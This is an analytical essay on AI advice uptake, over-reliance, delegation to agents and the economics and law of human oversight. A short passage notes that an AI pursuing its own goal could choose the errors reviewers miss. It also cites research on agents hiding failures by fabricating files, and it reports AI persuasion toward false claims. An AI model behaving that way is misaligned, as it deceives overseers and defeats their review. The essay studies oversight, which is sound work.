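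In Almog's experiment, freelancers used AI advice less when an evaluator could see how often they used it. The consequences were more realistic because a better-paid job was at stake. The experiment also showed that the freelancers were afraid of looking unsure of themselves. Afterward, they chose whether their public review would emphasize their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. More than twice as many chose confidence when the review would also reveal how much they had used the AI. In another group, the workers knew that Almog had assured the evaluator that they all had good track records, but they still avoided the AI's advice.

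Software also keeps records, while advice from a colleague in the hallway usually leaves none. A professional who fears blame both for following the software and for overruling it may prefer not to open it. Companies could reduce this fear by judging staff only on the quality of their final decisions. They would still need records of overrides to check whether the advice is good, but a separate team could study those without naming employees to their managers.

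Unrequested help can hurt people's pride even if nobody else sees it. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025), 761 American workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions they asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and in others the help arrived unasked. Unrequested help made them feel less competent and independent, which made them less willing to accept it. A second experiment with 571 people found the same effect whether the AI offered help or provided it without asking.

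This seems to conflict with the trials of clinical decision support, where systems that gave advice automatically did far better than those that clinicians had to consult. The trials are stronger evidence, because they measured what clinicians did with real patients. Automatic advice can annoy people and still change more decisions than advice that is available on request but that nobody requests. Clinicians may also be less offended by a check that applies to every prescription than by a message that singles them out.

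### Authority and liability

The person who sees the advice may not have the authority to act on it. A nurse who sees a recommendation to change a drug that only a doctor can prescribe must persuade the doctor. DellaVigna and colleagues asked employees in cities that had not adopted a change that succeeded in a trial what would have helped most. The employees ranked having leaders make the change a priority above money, staff and training, and they ranked stronger evidence and simple reminders last. Forty-five city policymakers who had not taken part in the trials gave similar answers, which suggests that the employees were not just blaming their bosses.

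People who do have the authority may hesitate because they are personally liable. In interviews by Yu and Talwalkar, professionals worried about legal, professional and political consequences. One public-sector interviewee said that people can explain a human mistake, for instance as carelessness, but that an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain. Another said that lawyers now find it slightly shameful even to use ChatGPT for legal work. Official support seems to help. Clinicians at one hospital became more interested after it introduced its own secure language model.

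The law can penalize early users. In malpractice cases, courts usually ask whether a doctor gave the care that a competent colleague would have given. A doctor who harms a patient with an unusual treatment that software recommended is therefore more likely to be held liable than one who harms a patient with the usual treatment, even if the software is right more often. Once most doctors follow such advice, ignoring it could become legally riskier than following it.

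A person can have good reason to hesitate over AI advice even when following it would benefit the organization. Suppose that following an advisor in 100 difficult cases would prevent eight serious errors but cause two new ones, leaving the hospital and its patients with six fewer. The doctor would get no credit for the eight prevented errors, because nobody could tell which patients would have suffered them, but could be sued over each of the two new ones. More evidence of the advisor's accuracy would not solve this problem unless it also changed who is liable for those two errors.

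A hospital could officially approve the AI advisor and accept liability for harm when staff follow its advice. But protecting staff unconditionally would be a mistake, because doctors would have less reason to look for errors. It would be better to protect those who checked the recommendation against what they knew about the patient, whether or not they followed it.

Organizations can also have good reasons to refuse AI. Ali and colleagues found that some would limit or reject it to protect their neutrality or the trust of the communities they serve. An aid agency that loses a community's trust may no longer be able to work there, however accurate its software is.

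### Why governments lag

Most of these obstacles are worse in government. In Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob argues that the US federal government is falling behind companies in using AI. Agencies have old computer systems, sensitive data in incompatible formats and many records that exist only on paper. They struggle to hire technical staff, and their purchasing rules cause delays. Officials who try something new take a risk and gain little if it works, like the doctor in the example above. Agencies also face less pressure to keep up because, unlike companies, they can't lose customers to a competitor.

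Vaintrob expects the gap to widen. Most of these causes will persist, while companies that profit from AI gain money and experience that make further adoption easier. A constant delay also matters more as AI improves faster. Suppose the power of AI systems doubles every year and an agency always uses systems that are two years old. If a company's systems have a power of 4 today, the agency's have a power of 1. Four years later the figures are 64 and 16. The ratio is still four to one, but the difference has grown from 3 to 48. If the doubling time gets shorter, the ratio grows too. An agency that answers questions about pensions may still do well enough with an old system, but one that inspects the newest AI models may not.

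Vaintrob's figures are from 2025 or earlier. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The military had 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies lagged furthest. But the number of AI uses those agencies disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

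The 2026 surveys confirm that businesses are still adopting AI. Because the Census survey covers only businesses, it cannot show whether the gap with government has widened. The newer figures weaken one of Vaintrob's arguments, that organizations using AI were starting to report real value from it. Most executives still see no effect on productivity, and the share of organizations reporting any effect on profit has not risen. For now, an agency that uses less AI than a typical company may not be far behind in what it gets done. A better comparison would be with large businesses, since federal agencies are large too, and with the few companies that have changed how they work.

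Government can move quickly when a priority comes from the top and fits an existing routine. After a September 2026 executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", the Census Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its business survey, starting on October 19. The bureau only had to change the wording of an existing questionnaire, much like the changes to existing letters that cities found easy to make. It is much harder to connect an AI advisor to old benefit records and train thousands of officials to use it.

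Slow adoption may not be the cautious choice. Vaintrob argues that pressure to use AI will keep growing, and that a crisis or a visible failure could then force agencies to adopt it in a hurry. They would have less time and fewer experienced staff to test the systems, which would also be more powerful by then. The government might also have to buy from fewer companies, which would weaken its bargaining position. An agency that starts earlier can make its mistakes on less important tasks.

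This argument is plausible, but it assumes that early experience will stay useful. Clean data, faster purchasing and staff who know how to test software should help with almost any future system, but familiarity with the quirks of a 2025 chatbot probably won't. Waiting also has the benefit of letting other organizations discover faults first. Vaintrob acknowledges that steady adoption could make officials careless about the risks, and that AI in government could give its suppliers too much influence. The safest approach is therefore close to Vaintrob's main recommendations: to invest early in data, skills and testing, and to delay the uses where a failure would do the most harm.

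Agencies might adopt AI late anyway, so Vaintrob also recommends preparing for them to do it in a rush. Outside experts could form teams ready to join an agency at short notice, and developers could build and test tools before anyone in government asks for them. Something similar helped in Flint, where volunteers had built the model three years before the lawsuit made the city return to it in 2019.

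## Whether people would heed a more capable advisor

Most of the evidence on uptake comes from risk scores, alerts and early language models, and few of those advisors were clearly better than the best human experts. People might respond differently to an advisor that was better than any expert and could discuss its advice. Nobody has tested such an advisor on important decisions in a real organization. But we can ask which of the known reasons for ignoring advice depend on the advisor being weak.

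| Why good advice went unused or did no good | Example | Would a more capable advisor help? |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the advice was wrong or unnecessary | Hospital alerts | Yes, by raising fewer false alarms |
| The person knew something the advisor did not | Meehl's broken leg | Yes, if the person can tell the advisor |
| Getting the advice took too long | MYCIN | Yes |
| Acting on it was nobody's job | City letters | Partly, by drafting and scheduling the work |
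| Following it cost employees money | Soccer-ball cutters in Sialkot | Not unless the owner changes how they are paid |
| The employee feared blame | Loan officers | Not unless the employer changes who is blamed |
| The person could not tell good advice from bad | Nigerian health workers | Probably not, since better advice can be harder to judge |

A very capable advisor might notice that the cutters were losing money by using the new die and suggest the bonus that got some Sialkot firms to adopt it, but the owner would still have to pay that bonus.

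### An advisor that can argue its case

Unlike an alert, a language model can answer a doctor who thinks it is wrong. It can explain its reasoning and change its advice if the doctor is right. It can also adapt a recommendation to the organization's budget and rules, and prepare the next steps. Penda's clinical officers followed most red alerts only partly. They might have followed more of them fully if the AI had already filled in the order for the missing test.

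Conversation changes minds more than a fixed message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults changed their political views 41% to 52% more after a conversation with an AI than after reading a message it wrote.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The AI moved them about 14 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8 points, although they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. Professional canvassers moved them 7 points.

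The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline matters little for a decision that someone makes right after the conversation, but it matters more for a policy that a minister has to defend for a year. The minister could, however, ask the AI to go over the argument again.

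AI has also persuaded people to act, which is different from changing their opinions. In another of the experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more, and people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

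The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathized with the cause. An AI advisor may therefore be better at getting a willing manager to act than at winning over a skeptical one. Signing a petition is also easy, and the participants were paid to have the conversation, whereas a busy official can end it.

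People say they follow AI advice on more serious matters too. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who discussed these topics said they had followed its advice, and more than 60% said they had done so even when the stakes were high. But 60% of a control group that talked about hobbies also said they had followed its advice, so some of the 76% may reflect easy suggestions or a wish to please the researchers. These rates are far above those for most hospital alerts, but participants chose the topic themselves and nobody checked what they did. Their well-being improved no more in the long run than the control group's.

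### Persuasion works for bad advice too

An AI advisor that argues well can also persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first study, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. People who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments more highly than did those who heard the case against it.

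Hackenburg's persuasion experiments support the same conclusion. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people whose conversation partner made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had made things up.

Neither result means that people will believe whatever they are told. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. But a capable advisor would rarely give an obviously bad justification, even for bad advice.

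Suppose an advisor is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its user accepts 48 of the right recommendations and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. If a wrong recommendation does as much harm as a right one does good, the user gains 48 − 4 = 44. Now suppose the advisor becomes so persuasive that the user accepts 90% of its recommendations, right or wrong. The gain rises to 72 − 18 = 54. But if each wrong recommendation does five times as much harm, the gain falls from 48 − 20 = 28 to 72 − 90 = −18. Persuasion made the user accept more advice by removing their ability to tell good advice from bad, and whether that helps depends on how much harm the wrong recommendations do.

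Developers can make an AI less able to persuade people of false claims. When Costello and colleagues instructed the AI to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its power to debunk them stayed about the same. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. This helps when the AI can identify its claims as false, but not when it is mistaken, which is the more likely problem with an advisor that is usually right.

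The developer may also have its own interests. In an experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one in five products was sponsored. People picked a sponsored product 22.4% of the time when it only appeared in search results, but 55.5% of the time when a chatbot promoted it, even though they had been warned and the products were labeled. They valued what they picked at least as much as other participants did, so the steering may not have harmed them. The risk is greater when a government takes advice from a company's AI on how to regulate that company.

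### Advice that is too good to check

The better an advisor is, the less its user can contribute by checking its reasoning. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how this happened in chess tournaments where people played with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

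Chess players accept a program's moves without understanding them because programs have won so many games. Williams reported an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and independent mathematicians could rely on proof-checking programs to confirm every step. Most advice has no long record of clear results, and no program can check it.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can judge an advisor without learning if its answers were right. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the right answer after each discussion, an AI that had been consistently right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had been consistently wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they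 did not, the figures were 38% and 48%, and they showed no sign of learning which AI to trust.

### How long a track record has to be

Even with feedback, it takes many decisions to tell a very good advisor from a fairly good one. Suppose a user wants to know whether an advisor is right 90% of the time or only 80%. The user accepts a 5% risk of mistaking an 80% advisor for a better one, and wants an 80% chance of recognizing a 90% advisor. If *p*₀ is the lower accuracy and *p*₁ the higher, the number of decisions with known results that the user needs is about

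*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For 80% and 90%, the formula gives (0.658 + 0.253) / 0.1 = 9.1, and squaring that gives about 83.

The table compares a hospital that learns the results of 20 decisions a day with a head of government who learns the results of four major decisions a year. In each row, the better advisor makes half as many errors.

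| Accuracies to tell apart | Decisions needed | Hospital | Head of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 33 | 2 days | 8 years |
| 80% and 90% | 83 | 4 days | 21 years |
| 90% and 95% | 184 | 9 days | 46 years |
| 98% and 99% | 987 | 7 weeks | 247 years |

These figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes errors are independent. An advisor that misunderstands inflation may get ten economic decisions wrong for the same reason, and the user learns little more from those ten than from one. Developers also replace their models every few months, so one version's record may not apply to the next.

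On the other hand, a head of government only needs to know whether the advisor is better than the alternative, not exactly how good it is. If the government's own judgment is right 60% of the time, showing that an advisor who is right 90% of the time is better takes only 13 decisions, or about three years. Outsiders can also test the advisor on questions that resolve quickly. And it can be reasonable to follow advice on weaker evidence than a statistical test requires, especially if waiting is harmful.

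### Judging AI by what people find hard

People who see only a few of an AI's results have to generalize from them, and they tend to assume that problems that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) gave 414 school math problems to the 2023 version of ChatGPT. It solved 82% of them and did about as well on problems that people found hard as on those they found easy. But participants predicted that it would solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. They also lost more confidence when they saw it fail an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

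This makes sense for people, since a student who can't add probably can't do calculus, but it can mislead when applied to AI. Dreyfuss and Raux tested the consequences by showing about 900 parents and expectant parents real failures of a usually helpful parenting-advice chatbot. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more understandable than others. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat would be an understandable failure, and advice on baby food would be a strange one. Parents' confidence in the chatbot fell 80% more after the strange failures. Afterward, 39% of those who had seen strange failures chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others.

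The same habit can make people trust AI too much after it does something impressive. In another experiment, participants assigned math problems to either an AI or a human. Humans were right on 78% of the problems that were easy for people and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of each type. The best plan was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. If the two types were equally common, this would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 66% for using only the AI and about 50% for using only humans.

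After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a humanlike manner. When the researchers presented it as a black box, only 15% did so, and the share who chose the best plan rose from 55% to 73%. A friendly personality may therefore make people worse at judging what an advisor can do.

A more recent experiment did not find the extra penalty for easy mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI that drew diagrams and made errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on a task that paid 50 cents if the AI succeeded. They bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error in ten diagrams and 21 cents after seeing five. Bids differed by only a cent or two between errors on simple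 diagrams and errors on complex ones, which could be due to chance.

This may be because the pattern was easy to see. Users can predict when a tool that fails on simple diagrams will go wrong, but they can't guess what a chatbot will do next if it answers a question about car seats with advice on baby food. If that is the reason, people could keep trusting an advisor that makes strange errors, as long as they knew when to expect them. That is hard to know when the advisor answers every kind of question. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who thought an AI was 10 points more accurate on one task expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate on the next, even when the tasks were unrelated. A finance minister who catches an advisor miscounting a committee's members may trust its budget forecast less, with little reason.

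### Letting the AI act

An organization doesn't need people to heed an AI's advice if it lets the AI act without their approval. Gwern argues that competition will push organizations from tool AIs, which only give people information, to agent AIs, which act on their own. Users want a finished result more than advice about how to get it. And as an AI gets faster, human approval takes up a growing share of the total time. If approval takes half the time, making everything else instantaneous can only double the speed, a limit that doesn't apply to a competitor that removes the approval step.

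Better accuracy adds to the pressure to stop checking an AI's decisions. Suppose it costs a company $5 to have an employee check a decision, and the employee catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking 200 decisions costs $1,000 and prevents one error on average, so checking is worthwhile only if the average error costs more than $1,000. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, that threshold rises to $10,000, and the company saves money by no longer checking decisions where the average error costs between $1,000 and $10,000.

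Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool. This argument would be weaker if most of an AI's intelligence still came from training it to predict existing data, with the ability to act added on top, but companies would still have the economic reasons to use agents.

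Software developers are starting to hand more work to AI agents. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work without approval for each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default for most subscription plans, after finding that users approved 97% of the agent's individual requests but rejected 39% of its proposed plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

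Software may be a special case because programmers can test code within minutes and usually restore an earlier version if something breaks. Elsewhere, three obstacles are likely to keep a person involved for longer. Some decisions belong by law to a particular person, such as a judge or a minister. Somebody has to be liable when things go wrong, and that person will want a say. Some choices can't be undone, so even a small chance of error may justify a delay. Gwern acknowledges that regulation, unusual situations and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the competitive pressure to adopt them to continue. That pressure is weaker where there is no competitor, as in much of government.

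Many people also want to make the final decision themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work situations. Respondents were often willing to let AI do much of a task if they could oversee it, approve it or make the final decision. This preference could change with experience, as it seems to have done among programmers.

Delegation also requires adoption, since an agent can't help an organization that never uses it. Delegation replaces thousands of small decisions to follow advice with one large decision to hand over the work. The cities that dropped successful letters and the firms in Sialkot that left a better die unused failed at that kind of decision.

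### A warehouse and a cabinet

Imagine that the same AI, better than any human expert, advises both a warehouse manager and a national cabinet.

In the warehouse, the AI recommends how much of each of 5,000 products to reorder. Within weeks, the manager can see from the shelves whether it recommended too much or too little. The manager can also follow its advice for a randomly chosen half of the products and compare the two halves, which gives hundreds of results in the first month. A bad recommendation does little harm, such as leaving the warehouse with too many garden hoses. The manager has the authority to place the orders and a budget to pay for them. The AI doesn't need to be persuasive, because its results are enough to show whether its advice is good. The manager will probably soon let it place orders by itself up to a spending limit, and then uptake will no longer be an issue.

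An AI advisor might recommend that a government close all schools at the start of an epidemic. The government may face this choice once in a generation, so ministers can't judge the AI by its record on similar decisions. If they close the schools and few people die, opponents can claim that the closure was unnecessary, and nobody can rerun the epidemic to check. Several ministers have to agree, and they can't hand the decision to the AI, because voters will hold them responsible and because weighing children's education against older people's lives is partly a question of values that no forecast can settle. Their choice may come down to how convincing the AI sounds, which is a poor guide to whether it is right.

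The cabinet could still learn something beforehand. If the AI made 20 forecasts a week of outcomes such as hospital admissions and sick leave, the government would have 83 results in about a month. Good forecasts would be a reason to believe its estimate of how fast the disease will spread, but a weaker reason to believe its advice about schools. Ministers could also ask AI systems from different developers to criticize the plan, although systems trained on similar data may share the same mistakes. They could also agree before any epidemic on the level of infection at which they would close schools, which would give them months instead of days to question the advice. The aid project in Bangladesh similarly agreed in advance on the forecast that would release its money.

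## Human approval as a safeguard and as a delay

The approval step that lets people stop bad advice also lets them discard good advice. A hospital that wants its doctors to act on more of an AI's recommendations can coach them, or require them to ask a supervisor before refusing one. Either measure will probably also let through more of the AI's mistakes. If the hospital lets the AI act without approval, patients no longer wait for a doctor to sign off, but nobody can stop a wrong prescription.

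### When a veto pays

Suppose an advisor is right with probability *p*. Acting on a good recommendation brings a benefit *B*, and acting on a bad one does harm *L*. A reviewer with a veto wrongly blocks a share *v* of the good recommendations and catches a share *c* of the bad ones. Per recommendation, the reviewer prevents harm of (1 − *p*)*cL* on average and gives up benefits of *pvB*. The veto pays if

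(1 − *p*)*cL* > *pvB*

So *L* must be more than *pv*/((1 − *p*)*c*) times as large as *B*. The table gives that multiple for three reviewers.

| Advisor is right | Reviewer blocks 10% of good advice and catches 50% of bad | Reviewer blocks 2% of good advice and catches 80% of bad | Reviewer blocks good and bad advice equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 1.8 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 99% | 20 | 2.5 | 99 |
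| 99.9% | 200 | 25 | 999 |

Each time the advisor's error rate falls by a factor of ten, a bad recommendation has to do about ten times as much harm to justify the same reviewer. If the harm from a bad restocking order is three times the benefit of a good one, a shop whose advisor is right 99% of the time would be better off without the reviewer in the second column. The harm from a fatal overdose is far more than 200 times the benefit of a typical correct prescription, so a hospital might keep that reviewer even if its advisor is right 99.9% of the time.

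Approval also takes time. If the wait reduces the value of each approved recommendation by 5%, the multiple for the same reviewer and a 99% advisor rises from 20 to 29, and if it reduces the value by half, the multiple rises to 109. But a manager who blocks a good recommendation today can often approve it tomorrow, and then the company loses only a day's benefit.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that each does a fixed amount of harm, but the errors people worry about most often don't fit this assumption. An AI advisor that misreads one guideline might recommend the same wrong dose for 500 patients. A reviewer who notices the error once can stop the rest. If the reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing it each time, the chance of missing it in all of the first five cases is only about 3%. But a reviewer who misreads the guideline in the same way will approve all 500 doses.

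Errors can also be deliberate. Someone who has tampered with an AI advisor, or an AI pursuing its own goal, would choose the errors reviewers are least likely to notice, so a reviewer who catches half of all accidental errors might catch almost none of the deliberate ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which AI agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files.

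Averages are also misleading when an error is irreversible. If each of a fund's trades has a 0.1% chance of bankrupting it, the fund has a 63% chance of going bankrupt within 1,000 trades, even if the average trade is very profitable. A reviewer who caught half of the ruinous trades would lower that chance to 39%.

### Following advice that is wrong

*Over-reliance* means following a wrong recommendation when the person could have caught the error. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a recommendation because an automated system produced it. People can also over-rely because they are in a hurry or fear being blamed for an override.

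*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the physicians who got unaltered recommendations. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

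If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. The trial can't show how much of this was automation bias, because the comparison group had good advice on all six cases, and even a physician who recognized every planted error would have had less help. A third group working without AI would have shown whether bad advice was worse than none. The error rate was also unrealistic, and physicians may be more suspicious of an advisor that is wrong half the time than of one that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

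In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer multiple-choice questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with the sources it cited and let them change their answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them.

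Physicians were much more likely to give up a right answer when they thought that a cited source supported the AI's wrong one. They kept their own answer in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 cases where they thought that no source supported the AI. Some may have judged a source to be supportive because the AI's answer had already convinced them. Paying attention to the sources was still sensible, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians saw support and on 66% of the others.

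The study's figures give estimates of *v* and *c* for these physicians. The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians still answered wrongly in 67 of those. It was wrong in the other 92, and the physicians answered correctly in 31 of those. They blocked about 10% of the good advice and caught about 34% of the bad. The AI alone was right 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians were with its help. A veto like theirs is worthwhile only if an AI error they catch matters more than twice as much as an error they introduce. With the same veto rates and an AI that was right 99% of the time, a caught error would have to matter about 31 times as much as an introduced one. Physicians might do better in a clinic, where examining the patient could reveal a reason to override the AI.

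Explaining AI advice may not help people catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this. Beginners seem especially vulnerable to wrong advice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

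### Why attention fades as errors become rare

A reviewer who checks 50 recommendations a day will see five errors a day if the advisor is right 90% of the time. At 99%, the reviewer will see one every two days, and at 99.9%, one every 20 days. At that rate, a glance gives the same result as a careful check on most days, so the reviewer has little reason to keep checking carefully.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are badly prepared for the rare emergency when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse, because an agent takes many steps quickly and keeps asking for permission. Experienced programmers cope by treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do and assuming code is correct if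 it passes its tests. People keep using these shortcuts because they usually work.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train an agent on its users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim, which lead users to check even less. The evidence that using AI damages people's ability to think is weaker, since it includes many self-reports and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays.

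*The Institutional Window* gives a formula for the loss of practice. Suppose people gain skill at a rate *φ* when they work through a case in which the AI failed, and lose it at a rate *γ* when they leave a case to the AI. If *π* is the AI's failure rate, they keep their skill only if the share of cases they work through themselves is at least

*h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*)

If *φ* is ten times *γ*, the share is 50% when the AI fails in 10% of cases and 91% when it fails in 1%. For radiology, the paper's estimate is more than nine cases in ten, which would cancel most of the time the AI saves.

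That estimate assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. The paper shows that if people also learn from checking the AI's correct answers, but learn less from them than from failures, the required share still rises as the AI improves. But the rise can be tiny. If people learn half as much from a correct answer as from a failure, the share in this example goes from 15% to 17%.

An employer can pay reviewers to stay alert, but this may cost more as the AI gets better. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) adds that the paradox arises under certain payment schemes.

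Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and catches half of the errors, and the employer pays a bonus for every case that turns out right. If the advisor is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything gets the bonus in 90% of cases, and one who checks carefully gets it in 95%. The bonus has to be $20 for those five percentage points to be worth $1. If the advisor is right 99% of the time, careful checking adds only half a percentage point, so the bonus has to be $200. At 99.9%, it has to be $2,000, and the employer pays it in nearly every case.

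Paying only for errors that the reviewer catches is much cheaper. With an advisor that is right 99% of the time, the reward still has to be $200, but the reviewer earns it in only about one case in 200, so it costs the employer about $1 per case. However, this also gives reviewers a reason to flag good recommendations, so the employer needs a way to tell which flags were right.

Planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest as a test of attention, would help with this. If 5% of cases contained a planted error, a $40 reward for catching one would be enough, and reviewers would see an error about once every 20 cases. But the planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real ones, and someone would have to make sure none reached a patient.

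According to Wharton's summary, leaders may rationally respond to the paradox by delaying better AI, relying on it completely, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps staff engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look for errors.

### Laws that require a human

Many governments have made human review their main safeguard. Citing a White House policy framework and several state bills, Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review has become the default answer in the United States to the risks of AI in government.

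Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies assign them. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. For example, if a faulty score led a welfare agency to stop a family's payments, the agency could blame the caseworker who approved the decision, even if the caseworker had three minutes to review it and could not see the data behind the score.

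Green would shift the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted it. This process would add to the delays that already keep useful software out of government, but it would also expose ineffective human oversight before anyone depended on it.

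The European Union's AI Act takes the approach that Green criticizes, although it is more specific than most such laws. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
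- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. European or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this double check.

None of this applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the rules take effect on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that a 2026 amendment postponed the rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Most of those standards are still unfinished.

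Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. A company might try to comply with a short lesson on automation bias and a stop button that reviewers never use. But the word "effectively" could be read more strictly, as requiring a company to test its reviewers on known errors and publish or at least record how many they found.

People who defend human review accept much of the evidence against it but blame how companies organize it. Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to investing in better oversight. The first is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to keep up with. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem, but explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a wrong answer more. The third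 is that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that training AI on human approval can't be the solution if the people approving have stopped paying attention.

These replies make a good case against abandoning review, but a weaker one for any particular remedy. Most of the remedies come from research on systems other than AI agents, and Mitchell and colleagues call for testing them with agents. They also mention early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

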